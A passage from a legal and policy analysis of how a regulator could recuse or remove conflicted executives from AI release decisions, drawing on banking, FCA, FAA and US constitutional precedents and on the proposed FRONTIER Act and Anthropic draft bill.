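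The rule on behaviour covers only "blatant or egregious" statements or conduct, so a manager who politely mentioned the launch date in every meeting would probably not break it. Certifiers must report interference to a company office, which investigates and then reports to the FAA. This keeps trivial complaints from reaching the regulator, but a certifier who already fears retaliation may not want to tell the company first.

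### Choosing a trigger for AI

| Power | Trigger | Timing | Target | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank removal | Misconduct, effect and culpability together | After the misconduct; suspension can come sooner | A director, officer or employee | Until the agency or a court ends it |
| UK approval | Fitness for a senior function | Before the person starts; withdrawal at any time | A person in one function at one firm | Until withdrawal or departure |
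| UK prohibition | Unfitness | At any time | An individual, across some or all firms | Until the regulator varies or revokes it |
| Clayton Act, section 8 | Director or officer posts at two competitors | While the overlap exists, or before a planned one | The person and the companies | While the overlap would be unlawful |
| Aviation certifiers | Lack of qualifications, or any reason the FAA considers appropriate | Before the person starts and at any time after | An employee who certifies for the FAA | Until the FAA approves the person again |

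A trigger based on position suits the hypothetical chair best. The regulator would need to prove only that the chair runs research or is due a launch bonus, and could issue the order without accusing the chair of anything. Because these facts are so easy to prove, the order should be mild, such as recusal from one release.

The regulator would still need a misconduct power for people who hide a conflict or defy an order. Advance approval could prevent many conflicts, but it requires the regulator to vet every senior decision-maker at every developer. There are few frontier developers, so the number of people would be manageable. The greater risk is that a developer would have to wait weeks to replace a committee member who left during a crisis. The FAA's law addresses this by letting some manufacturers appoint a certifier provisionally for up to 30 days.

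### A draft order for the hypothetical chair

Suppose a legislature lets the regulator order anyone with a vote on a release to recuse themselves if they run research or product development, or if they are due a bonus that depends on the release. An order against the chair might read as follows.

1. This order covers the decision whether, when and on what terms to release Model A outside the company. Trial releases to selected customers, changes to Model A's safety thresholds and releases of slightly modified versions are part of the same decision.
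2. The chair may not vote on the decision, preside over the committee's discussion of it or set the date of the vote.
3. The safety lead will send all test results directly to the voting members. The chair may read the results and comment in writing, but may not select, edit or summarise them for the members. The chair may not see the members' drafts or notes.
4. The chair may brief the members and answer their questions at one recorded meeting, and must leave before they discuss the decision.
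5. Until the vote, the chair may not discuss the release with any voting member outside that meeting. Members may send written questions through the company secretary, who will keep the questions and answers. Anyone may give an urgent safety warning directly if the company secretary receives a copy the same day.
6. A substitute will vote in the chair's place. The substitute may not report to the chair, directly or through anyone else, and may not hold company equity. Apart from a fixed fee, the substitute may not accept any payment from the company until a year after the vote. The company must name the substitute at least five working days before the vote, and the regulator may object.
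7. The company lawyer will preside. Four voting members must attend, including the substitute, and a release requires three votes in favour.
8. The chair may not influence the pay, appraisal or promotion of a member or tester because of their part in the decision.
9. The order ends when the committee makes a final decision, or after 90 days if that is sooner. The regulator may renew it if the conflict remains.
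10. Within five working days of the vote, the company will send the regulator the minutes, the attendance record, the recording, and the written comments, questions and answers. The chair and every voting member will sign a statement that they complied. The company will keep relevant messages for two years.

The order lets the chair brief the committee so that the members can still use the chair's knowledge. A persuasive briefing could influence the members as much as a vote, so the order requires the safety lead to provide the test results and the meeting to be recorded.

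The conditions on the substitute resemble those in a 2026 settlement between the FTC and two firearms manufacturers, Beretta and Ruger. Beretta had planned to buy up to 25% of Ruger's shares and nominate two of its directors. According to Mondaq, the proposed order allows Beretta to nominate only people with no material financial, employment or family ties to it. Beretta must notify the FTC before each nomination and may not pay the nominees until a year after they leave Ruger's board. Without the payment restriction, a company could reward a cooperative director with a consulting contract after the vote.

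The substitute also prevents the order from accidentally changing the committee's voting rules. Suppose a release needs three of five votes, the chair is certain to vote in favour, and each of the other four members independently has a 60% chance of doing so. These figures are invented, and real members influence one another.

| Arrangement | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| The chair votes | 82% |
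| The chair's seat is empty and a release still needs three votes | 48% |
| A substitute votes, also with a 60% chance of being in favour | 68% |

The drop from 82% to 68% comes from replacing a guaranteed vote in favour with an open-minded one. Leaving the seat empty would lower the chance of approval by another 20 points, only because there would be one fewer possible vote in favour. A regulator might want to make releases harder, but it should do so openly and not as a side effect of a conflict rule.

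The head of product would also need an order under the role test. The head of security, the safety lead and the company lawyer would still form a majority over the two substitutes, so the company would keep control of its decision. But it would have to find two qualified outsiders who owned none of its shares, possibly within a few weeks.

The 90-day limit roughly matches the quarter in which the chair could earn the bonus. If the committee postpones the decision until next quarter, that financial conflict disappears but the role conflict remains. The regulator would then have to decide whether the role conflict justifies renewing the order. It would also have to monitor the deadline, because a company could otherwise wait 90 days and hold the vote once the chair returns.

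The order does not cancel the bonus, so the chair would still have a reason to want a quick release and to look for ways around the order. Cancelling the bonus would remove that reason, but it would raise questions about the chair's employment contract that a restriction on voting mostly avoids.

### Informal influence

The chair's simplest way to evade the order would be to call a member at home or ask a friend on the product team to pass on a message. The chair could also influence the decision without contacting any member, for example by announcing a launch date to customers so that a vote against release would embarrass the company.

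Influence over the evidence would be harder to notice. The head of research may manage the engineers who build the tests or decide how much computing time they get. If a dangerous capability appears only after long testing, a shorter schedule could produce a reassuring report without anyone falsifying a result. Clause 3 of the draft order would not prevent this, since the safety lead can send the members results only from tests that were run.

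| Method of evasion | Evidence it might leave | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Private conversations with members | Calls, calendar entries, messages | Interview members separately and compare their accounts |
| Messages through a colleague | Similar wording in messages from different people | Search company messages about the release |
| Weaker or shorter tests | Changes to test plans, budgets or computing time | Compare the original plan with the tests that the company ran |
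| Edited test reports | Earlier drafts and version histories | Have an independent evaluator read the drafts |
| Threats or rewards | Changes in pay, appraisals or duties | Review the careers of members and testers a year later |
| Moving the decision elsewhere | Minutes of other committees, early customer access | Match the first outside use of the model to a recorded vote |

Changes to the tests are probably the easiest of these to detect, because computing systems record what ran and when. Private conversations are the hardest. A regulator could require members to discuss the release only on company systems, but it could not realistically monitor their homes or personal phones. The regulator would have to rely on people reporting these conversations, so the law would need to protect those who complained directly to it.

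Boeing's survey suggests another check. A regulator could ask all of a developer's testers and committee members, anonymously, whether anyone had pressed them to change a result or a vote. A committee of five, for example, is too small for anonymity, so the regulator would have to combine answers from several teams or releases. It should also collect the answers itself, since a company might withhold embarrassing results. The results could show the regulator where to inspect, though they could not prove that a particular person broke an order.

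Members may also know what the chair wants without being told. A safety lead who hopes to work at the company for another ten years can guess how the head of research would react to a vote against release. Clause 8 protects the safety lead's pay and promotion, but it cannot protect their working relationship with the head of research. The substitute is useful partly because someone with no future at the company has less to lose.

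### A subordinate as the stand-in

Suppose the company ignores clause 6 and nominates the deputy head of research as the substitute. The deputy knows the model well, owns $1 million of equity and is due no launch bonus. If the release is expected to raise the company's value by 2%, the deputy has $20,000 at stake, compared with the chair's $700,000. But the deputy reports to the chair, who decides the deputy's next promotion and may expect a favourable vote. A purely financial test could therefore let the chair keep control of the seat.

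Existing laws guard against this kind of substitution. For the rules on interlocking posts at banks, section 1818(e)(5) of the U.S. Code treats a person as a director if their "representative or nominee" serves as one. Mondaq's *All A-Board?* explains that the competition agencies read the Clayton Act's ban on interlocking posts in a similar way. They argue that an investment firm cannot avoid the ban by appointing a different representative to each competitor's board. An AI law could likewise count a subordinate's vote as the conflicted person's own.

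The company's reporting chart would usually show whether the substitute is the chair's direct subordinate, but it might not show whether they are a former deputy, a close friend or someone hoping to join the chair's team. The regulator could ask about these relationships in the substitute's declaration and check whether the substitute took a job or contract with the company soon after the vote.

Voting records would be much less informative. Suppose an honest substitute would agree with the chair on 80% of releases because most decisions are fairly clear. The substitute would then have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of agreeing four times in a row. A regulator that treated four matching votes as proof of control would accuse many honest people. A better test would need more votes, and a developer might take years to make enough major releases.

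Finding an independent stand-in is hardest when the conflicted person runs the company. OpenAI's chief executive can designate someone else to decide on a release, but almost any employee they chose would ultimately report to them. An order recusing the chief executive would therefore have to move the decision to the board or its Safety and Security Committee. At Anthropic, the decision would have to go to the board, or to directors with no role in management. At both companies, the order would also need to give the directors direct access to the people who ran the tests.

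## Issuing an order and challenging it in court

The draft order against the hypothetical chair would last at most 90 days, but contested removals under existing laws often take years. In the meantime, regulators rely on an interim order, which takes effect before the full hearing. If a recusal has to happen within days, the interim order may matter more than the final judgment, because the committee will probably vote before a court decides the case.

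### From suspicion to judgment in American banking

A federal regulator that wants to remove a banker follows the procedure in 12 U.S.C. § 1818 and its own rules.

1. The regulator investigates. It can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Before bringing charges it often sends a "15-day letter", which invites the banker to explain why it should not.
2. It serves a notice that states the alleged facts and sets a hearing for 30 to 60 days later. The banker can ask for a different date.
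3. The banker has 20 days to file an answer.
4. An administrative law judge, who works for the government and not for the courts, hears the evidence and recommends a decision. A banker who doesn't turn up is treated as agreeing to the removal.
5. The agency's leaders decide the case within 90 days of telling both sides that it is ready for decision. They must give written findings of fact.
6. A removal order takes effect 30 days after service.
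7. The banker has 30 days to appeal to the federal court of appeals for the bank's home region or for Washington, D.C. The judges look for legal errors and ask whether substantial evidence supports the findings. The order stays in force meanwhile unless they suspend it.

If the banker contests the case, the order normally can't bind them until at least 60 days after the notice, even if the agency decides on the day of the hearing. Cases can take years, during which AI developers could release several generations of models. The FDIC brought proceedings against Harry Calcutt, who had run a Michigan bank, in 2013 and ordered his removal in December 2020. Before the FDIC issued that order, a second judge had to rehear the case after a Supreme Court ruling on how agencies appoint their judges. In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the appeals court should have returned the case to the FDIC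 after finding legal errors in the agency's decision.

The regulator can act much faster by suspending the banker when it serves the notice, if it decides this is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The suspension takes effect at once. The banker has 10 days to ask a federal district court to lift it. Unless the court does so, the suspension lasts until the regulator drops the charges or a final order replaces it.

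The Constitution limits how long a suspended person can wait for a hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the FDIC had suspended the president of a small Iowa bank without a hearing after a grand jury charged him with crimes including false statements to the FDIC. It used a separate power that applies to bankers facing serious criminal charges. He was entitled to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days after that. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a wait of up to 90 days was acceptable, because the public interest was strong and the grand jury's charge was independent assurance that the suspension had some basis. The Court warned that an unjustified delay would become unconstitutional at some point.

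An AI regulator would have no grand jury to support its suspicions, but the chair's bonus letter would leave little room for error about whether the bonus exists. A court would probably uphold a short recusal imposed before any hearing if the hearing followed within a few weeks. The regulator's case would be weaker if the alleged conflict were a friendship or a private promise, since it could easily be wrong about those.

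### How a British tribunal reviewed the Staley ban

Under British law, the FCA must send a warning notice, allow at least 14 days for a reply and then issue a decision notice. The person has 28 days to refer the decision to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court that hears the evidence for itself, including evidence the FCA never saw. If they do, the FCA can't impose the ban until the tribunal and any appeal court have finished.

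The case of Jes Staley, the former Barclays chief executive, shows how long that can take. It concerned a letter Barclays sent the FCA on 8 October 2019 that played down his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein and misstated when they were last in contact. Staley referred the FCA's decision to the tribunal on 26 June 2023, and the tribunal ruled exactly two years later.

The tribunal upheld the FCA's main findings. It found that Staley knew both statements were inaccurate and acted recklessly in approving the letter, according to *Staley v FCA* (2025), a summary from 4 Stone Buildings, the chambers of one of the FCA's barristers. The tribunal also agreed that he had breached the rules on integrity, openness with regulators and disclosure. The ban covers senior management and other influential posts at financial firms.

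However, the tribunal reduced Staley's fine from £1.8 million to £1,107,306.92. It took into account his loss of deferred shares, which Barclays had refused to let him receive after the FCA issued its decision notice, as the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* explains.

The tribunal sets fines itself, but when someone challenges a ban, it can only dismiss the challenge or send the matter back to the FCA with its own findings. It therefore asks whether the FCA could reasonably have decided on the ban. In Staley's case it held that the ban "was open to the FCA", according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025). This deference probably made little difference to him, because the tribunal itself considered his conduct a serious failure of judgement.

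Other cases show the same contrast. Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal moderates the FCA’s enthusiasm for high fines* (2025) found that, in the period it reviewed, the tribunal lowered the penalty in every case the FCA won. Solicitors Journal's *Fenech v Financial Conduct Authority* reports a 2026 ruling on pension advice in which the tribunal upheld two bans but cut the fines by about 90% and 94%.

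| Person | Fine the FCA wanted | Fine after review | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley | £1.8 million | £1,107,306.92 | Upheld |
| Heather Dunne, pension transfer specialist | £399,817 | £41,230 | Upheld |
| Richard Fenech, owner of her firm | £270,646 | £16,046 | Upheld |

A ban may not survive a challenge if a tribunal rejects the regulator's case on the facts. The FCA wanted to fine a mortgage broker named Markou £25,000 and ban him for recklessness, but the tribunal rejected its case on the facts and considered the ban outside the range of reasonable decisions, according to Financial Institutions News. The Court of Appeal then restored the ban because it found he had been reckless, as Mondaq's *FCA successfully appeals Upper Tribunal decision in Markou v Financial Conduct Authority* reports.

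An AI regulator whose orders were reviewed by a similar tribunal could expect some latitude in choosing between remedies such as recusal and reassignment, but it would still have to prove the conflict. If Britain's rule against imposing a ban during a challenge also applied to recusals, the chair could defeat a 90-day order just by challenging it.

### European rights to a hearing and a court

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm them. It also gives them access to their file and requires the institution to give reasons. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent court.

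Under the AI Act, a company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, although the Commission can act sooner in urgent cases. That right belongs to the company, so if the company promised to exclude its chair from safety decisions and the Commission made the promise binding, the chair would have to rely on the Charter to demand a hearing.

The chair could also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, even if the Commission had addressed it only to the company, and would normally have two months to do so. They would have to show that the decision concerned them directly and individually, which should be easy if it named them. The decision would remain in force during the case unless a judge suspended it. Unlike the chair, a banker whom the European Central Bank removes can first ask an internal board to review the decision.

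### Two American designs for emergency orders

In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos, with very little procedure. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply after Amazon told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, according to sources in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The Commerce Department relied on export controls, a use of those laws that Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. The restrictions lasted from 12 June to 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government had still given no official explanation on 18 June, when House members from both parties wrote to ask for one, according to Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers* (2026).

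Two proposals would replace this improvisation with a fixed procedure. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would issue an order and a court would review it later. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated privately in Congress, the department would have to ask a judge to act. Politico first reported the draft on 16 October, and the law firm Baker Botts summarised it in November in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

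| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the order | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal district judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request |
| What the order can do | Suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model | Halt a model's release or use |
| Minimum harm | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | The same scale of harm, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control |
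| Other federal bodies | May not restrict a model because of such a risk, and nor may the President | May not suspend a model |

The U.S. House bill lets the Secretary begin with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary view that the risk is imminent. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem or object, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too imminent to allow this.

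- The order binds the company immediately.
- The company has until day 10 to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and hand over everything it was based on.
- If the company applies on day 10, the Secretary must decide by day 40.
- The provisional order lapses on day 45 at the latest, unless a final order has replaced it. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons.
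- A final order issued on day 45 lapses on day 135. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only after making a new finding on the facts as they then stand.

A company that applies on day 1 can shorten this. The Secretary would have to decide by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse a week later unless a final one replaced it. But the department that issued the order also holds the hearing, and the Secretary can choose the official who runs it.

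Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims. The Secretary could therefore apparently stop a launch for six weeks, let the provisional order lapse, and avoid ordinary court review. The bill does prevent the Secretary from issuing the same provisional order again unless the facts are materially different.

A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a timetable within 10 days. The judge can overturn the order if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Filing the case does not suspend the order. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations carry up to 10 years in prison.

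Anthropic's draft has the advantage of putting someone outside the executive branch in charge of the decision. Anthropic also has an interest in it, because it lost the use of its best models to a government order four months earlier. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

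Senators are working on a third version, which would let the government block a model and let the company challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This makes it closer to the FRONTIER Act.

### Which design suits a recusal

Neither proposal would apply to the hypothetical chair, because a launch bonus is not an imminent catastrophe. But Congress could copy either procedure into a law on conflicts of interest.

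Asking a judge first needn't be slow. Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and, in an emergency, without hearing the other side. An order issued without notice lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same length of time. The regulator would normally have to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm, which is difficult when its evidence is about an employee's bonus rather than the model. Congress could remove that requirement, as the FRONTIER Act does for lawsuits to enforce emergency orders.

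Letting the regulator act first still seems better for a short recusal, as long as a judge reviews the order before the vote. A mistaken order keeps the chair out of one vote, and the committee can still hear the chair's briefing. Waiting too long could let a conflicted committee publish a model that nobody can recall. The regulator should have to persuade a judge before ordering removal or an industry-wide ban, because those orders do much more damage if wrong and are rarely needed within days.

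The draft order against the chair could then follow this timetable.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday | The regulator sees the bonus in the chair's declaration and asks the company for the bonus letter and the date of the vote |
| Tuesday | The company replies |
| Wednesday | The regulator sends the company and the chair its evidence and a draft order |
| Friday | After considering their replies, the regulator issues a reasoned interim order |
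| Second Monday | The company names a substitute |
| Second Friday | A judge hears all three sides and confirms, changes or ends the order |
| Third Monday | Earliest date for the vote |

The process takes two weeks, so a company could avoid the order by having its committee vote before the process ends. To prevent this, the law would need to freeze the decision from the regulator's first request or let the regulator make the committee vote again. The freeze should be short, because otherwise the regulator could delay any launch just by asking questions.

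### Who may sue

Both the company and the excluded person should be able to challenge an order, because their interests can differ. A company that wants good relations with its regulator may readily accept the chair's exclusion. In another case, the company may want to fight the order while the chair would rather recuse themselves quietly than have the bonus discussed in court.

The bank procedure already makes the accused banker a party. Britain goes further by letting either the individual or the firm take the case to the tribunal when a regulator withdraws someone's approval for a senior post.

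The FRONTIER Act gives individuals less opportunity to challenge an order. Its emergency orders bind the developer and anyone else who knows of the order and helps the developer break it, so an employee could face penalties for ignoring one. But only the developer can apply for the administrative hearing. The bill doesn't make clear who can sue over a final order, though an employee might persuade a court to hear their case under general administrative law. A law aimed at individuals would need to specify whether they can sue.

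The individual also needs enough money to challenge the order. A frontier developer can have lawyers in court the next morning, while a safety lead may have to find and pay for their own. If the company and the employee disagree about the order, the company's lawyers can't properly represent both, so the law might require the company to pay for separate advice.

### What the Constitution requires

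*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is the main case on how much of a hearing the chair must get. The Supreme Court held that the government could stop a man's disability benefits without a full hearing beforehand, because he could reply in writing first and have a hearing later. Courts applying the decision weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that procedure.

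The chair's private interest in avoiding recusal is fairly small because the chair keeps the job and salary. The bonus letter makes a mistake unlikely, and the government has good reason to hurry, so two days to reply in writing would probably be enough. Removal takes away a livelihood, so it would usually call for a full hearing, and the case for one is even stronger with a lifetime ban.

Who makes the decision can also create legal problems. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties. The agency had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, in its internal proceedings. The Court reasoned that fines meant to punish or deter are the kind of remedy traditionally left to courts with juries.

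A recusal order takes no money from anyone, so it probably does not require a jury under *Jarkesy*. Removal probably doesn't either, since courts have traditionally been able to control people's conduct without a jury, but the Supreme Court has not settled the point. A banker could argue that a permanent ban is meant largely to punish. An AI regulator that also wanted to fine the chair, or make the chair pay the $300,000 bonus to the government, should expect to try that part of the case before a jury.

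A company might try to stop the proceedings before they begin. *Axon v. FTC* (2023) lets anyone who claims that an agency's structure is unconstitutional go straight to federal district court without waiting for the agency's final decision, because having to go through an illegitimate proceeding is itself the injury. The decision doesn't cover claims that the agency merely has the facts wrong. The FRONTIER Act preserves constitutional challenges even to provisional orders, and a well-funded developer would very likely try one against any new regulator.

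Under *Loper Bright*, a court that reaches the merits does not defer to the regulator's interpretation of the statute, but it can still defer to the regulator's findings of fact. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define which interests count as conflicts. A regulator with that authority would be in a much better position than one trying to infer a power over individuals from the word "governance".

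### Regulators' independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The U.S. Congress used to protect some regulators from politics by letting the President dismiss their leaders only for a good reason. The Supreme Court ended this protection for most of the federal government in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Six justices held that the President could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving one of the reasons listed in the law. They reasoned that the commission exercises executive power, which belongs to the President, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected its members.

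The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve and some specialised courts outside the regular judiciary are different. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court separately ruled the same day that the administration had failed to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook argue her case when Trump dismissed her for cause. A person in a protected post can therefore still be entitled to a hearing, but Congress can no longer protect most regulators' posts in this way.

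An AI commission modelled on the old Federal Trade Commission would offer little independence, since the President could dismiss any member who refused to exclude a critic from safety decisions. The FRONTIER Act gives its emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, a cabinet member, so it isn't designed to provide such independence.

This strengthens the case for Anthropic's approach of requiring a judge. Federal judges serve for life, and *Slaughter* does not let the President dismiss them. Congress might also be able to create a specialised tribunal whose members are protected from dismissal, but this would be risky because the Court has not decided whether such protection is allowed. State regulators are another option, since *Slaughter* concerns the President's control of federal officials. But state law determines how independent those regulators are, and governors may want influence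 over them too.

### How governments and companies could misuse the power

A government could use the power against its critics because nearly everyone senior at a frontier developer has a conflict. All five members of the hypothetical committee own equity. If the law disqualified anyone with more than $15,000 of it, the regulator could target whichever member it disliked and support the order with accurate evidence.

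*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) gives critics some protection. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the RAISE Act's oversight office. The National Rifle Association alleged that, after a school shooting in 2018, she offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise an organisation but may not use their regulatory power to make private companies punish it for its views.

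A similar case in AI might involve an official who hints that a developer will avoid an investigation if it takes an outspoken researcher off its release committee. The researcher could sue even if the developer had broken a rule, because the insurers Vullo regulated had also broken the law and that did not excuse her alleged threat. But suing may not help much, because a private hint is hard to prove and the official may be immune from damages. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

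Recent events suggest that worry about political influence is reasonable. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the government's AI safety centre, where Paul Christiano is an adviser, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the closer link could bring the centre more attention and money. The Associated Press also reports that the centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

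This makes the centre a poor choice for deciding which executives have conflicts, at least for now, although it doesn't prove that anyone has changed a finding. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, and its director lost the job within days of being hired in April. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June commentary by a former White House official, said that nobody knew what standards a model had to meet for the government to allow its release. A regulator without published standards can treat two similar companies differently without having to explain why.

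Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this. The Pentagon banned the company in February 2026, before the Commerce Department's June order, and Anthropic won a preliminary court victory in the Pentagon dispute on 26 March, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. If officials had also had the power to exclude Anthropic's executives, people would have wondered about the officials' motives even if the conflicts were real.

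Companies could misuse the power against their own safety staff. Suppose the safety lead objects to a release, and the next day the company tells the regulator that the safety lead's sister works for a rival. That might be true, and a neutral rule might disqualify the safety lead for it. But the company may have known about the sister for years and reported the conflict only because the safety lead objected.

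Senior managers sometimes go after people who raise concerns. In an earlier case, in 2018, British regulators fined Staley £642,430 over his attempt to find out who wrote a whistleblower's letter. An executive like that could use a conflict rule to sideline a troublesome employee while appearing to protect safety.

### Safeguards against misuse

Written findings would do the most to expose a selective order. The regulator should have to identify the interest, the decision it affects and why disclosure would not be enough. It should also have to list the other voters with similar interests and explain why it treated them differently. In the hypothetical case, a regulator that issued an order against the safety lead over $500,000 of equity would have to explain why the head of product could vote while holding $5 million.

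Most of the explanation should be public, and a judge should see everything. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions for trade secrets and security, and to send Congress every emergency order within three days. If an order is against a person, the Secretary would also need to protect that person's privacy, perhaps by publishing the person's job and the type of conflict but not the exact holdings or a relative's name.

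The order should be as narrow as the conflict allows. It should cover one decision and shouldn't restrict what the person can tell journalists, Congress or the regulator. The draft order's ban on contacting committee members is acceptable because it protects the vote, but a general gag on the chair would serve the company or the government more than the public. A company could also use a broad order to stop a safety lead from running tests, even if the conflict affected only the vote.

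An expiry date protects people when nobody wants to reopen their case. After 90 days, the regulator would have to show with current evidence that the conflict still existed. A rule against repeating interim orders on the same facts, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would stop the regulator from using a series of them to keep someone out for a year. Renewal should be quick when the facts haven't changed.

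Several precautions would help against false or opportunistic reports from companies. A company could be required to declare every voter's conflicts on the same date, before anyone had seen the test results. If it reported a safety employee soon after they objected to a release, the regulator could interview the employee privately and make sure the objection still reached the committee. The regulator could also choose the replacement, so that the company could not replace a sceptic with a supporter.

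The regulator's own staff need conflict rules at least as strict as those they enforce. Section 208 already covers federal officials' investments, and other ethics rules generally keep officials out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year. But if an official who left OpenAI four months ago is deciding whether to exclude an executive at Anthropic, the one-year restriction doesn't automatically apply, because OpenAI isn't a party to the case. A law for this industry should treat a former employer's direct rivals like the former employer. That would make hiring harder, because so few people have worked on frontier models and most of them have worked for one of a handful of companies.

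Congress could also require the regulator to record every contact with the White House about a case and give the record to the judge. There is some precedent for going further. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a ban on private lobbying of officials who decide formal cases applies even to the President and his staff. The Supreme Court might disagree after *Slaughter*, since it now puts so much weight on the President's control over officials. A record-keeping duty is easier to defend, because the President could still give instructions and the judge would know about them.

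## Effects on employment, equity and investor contracts

Most disputes over a recusal should be small, because recusal changes a person's duties without ending their employment contract. Employers normally choose who sits on their committees, so someone who misses one vote has lost little that their contract promised. Removal can end the contract, and an executive who loses their job may also lose shares and severance worth millions of dollars, which gives them a much stronger reason to sue.

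### What the hypothetical chair could lose

Suppose $6 million of the chair's $20 million of equity has not vested, so the chair would forfeit it by leaving. It vests at $500,000 a quarter. The chair's salary is $1.4 million a year. The chair also has a "good reason" clause, common in American executives' contracts, which allows them to resign with severance if the company materially reduces their duties. The severance is a year's salary plus a year's vesting, or $3.4 million.

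| Term | Recusal from one release | Reassignment off the committee | Removal as head of research, then dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| $300,000 bonus | Payable if the model ships on time | Probably payable if the model ships on time | Usually lost if the chair leaves before the payment date |
| $6 million of unvested equity | Keeps vesting | Keeps vesting | Lost, except for any part that severance covers |
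| $3.4 million severance | Probably not payable | Payable if the loss of duties is material and the chair resigns | Payable unless the company dismisses the chair for "cause" |

The draft order leaves the bonus in place. The chair has no vote on the launch but still collects $300,000 if the other members release the model on time, and nothing if they delay. The contract promised payment for a launch and did not promise the chair a say in the decision, which weakens any complaint that the substitute caused the loss. A law that cancelled the bonus would give the company a defence for not paying it. The law would also need to stop the company from paying the same sum under another name, such as a retention award.

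Many good-reason clauses copy a timetable from federal tax regulations, under which the executive must complain within 90 days of the change and the company then has at least 30 days to reverse it. If the chair complained about a recusal on day 60, the chair would be back on the committee by day 90 unless the regulator renewed the order.

Reassignment is harder, because the company can't reverse it without breaking the order. If the committee seat was a large enough part of the job, the chair could resign with $3.4 million in severance and join a rival. This would give the company a reason unrelated to safety to fight the order. A statute could provide that compliance with an order is never "good reason" to resign with severance. It should also stop the company from treating a no-fault order as "cause" for dismissal, since the chair would then lose the severance even if they had disclosed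 everything.

### Dismissal law in the United States, Britain and Germany

Most American employment is "at will", which means either side can end it at any time for any lawful reason. Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause after a probationary period. The chair's protection therefore comes mainly from the contract, although laws against discrimination and retaliation still apply.

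British employees can claim unfair dismissal after two years' service, a period that falls to six months on 1 January 2027. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, one potentially fair reason for dismissal is that the employee could not stay in the job without breaking a legal restriction, which would cover someone under an industry-wide prohibition order. The employer must still act reasonably, for example by considering other posts. A head of research who is recused from one vote can still do almost all of their job, so a company that used the recusal as an excuse to dismiss them would probably lose an unfair dismissal claim.

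Germany's Dismissal Protection Act covers most employees after six months in workplaces with more than ten staff. To dismiss them, the employer needs a reason based on the person, their conduct or the needs of the business, and must first look for another suitable post. Losing a licence that the job requires can be a sufficient personal reason, so a lasting prohibition order probably would be too. The X-FAB case concerned only the loss of a data protection post, which is much closer to reassignment than to dismissal.

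German law already weakens dismissal protection for highly paid risk-takers at major banks. If one of them challenges a dismissal, the bank can ask the court to end the employment in return for severance, without giving a reason. A legislature could copy this rule for people who decide on AI releases, but this would also make it easier for a company to dismiss a safety lead it finds inconvenient.

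### American limits on changing contracts

The Contracts Clause of the U.S. Constitution prohibits states from passing laws that impair the obligation of contracts. It doesn't bind Congress, so the chair could use it against a California law but not against the FRONTIER Act, which is federal.

The leading recent case is *Sveen v. Melin* (2018). The Supreme Court upheld, by eight votes to one, a Minnesota law under which divorce automatically cancels a person's choice of their spouse as a life insurance beneficiary. As the opinion in Oregon State University's *The Contracts Clause* explains, a policyholder who disliked this result could simply name the former spouse again. JD Supra sets out the Court's two-part test:

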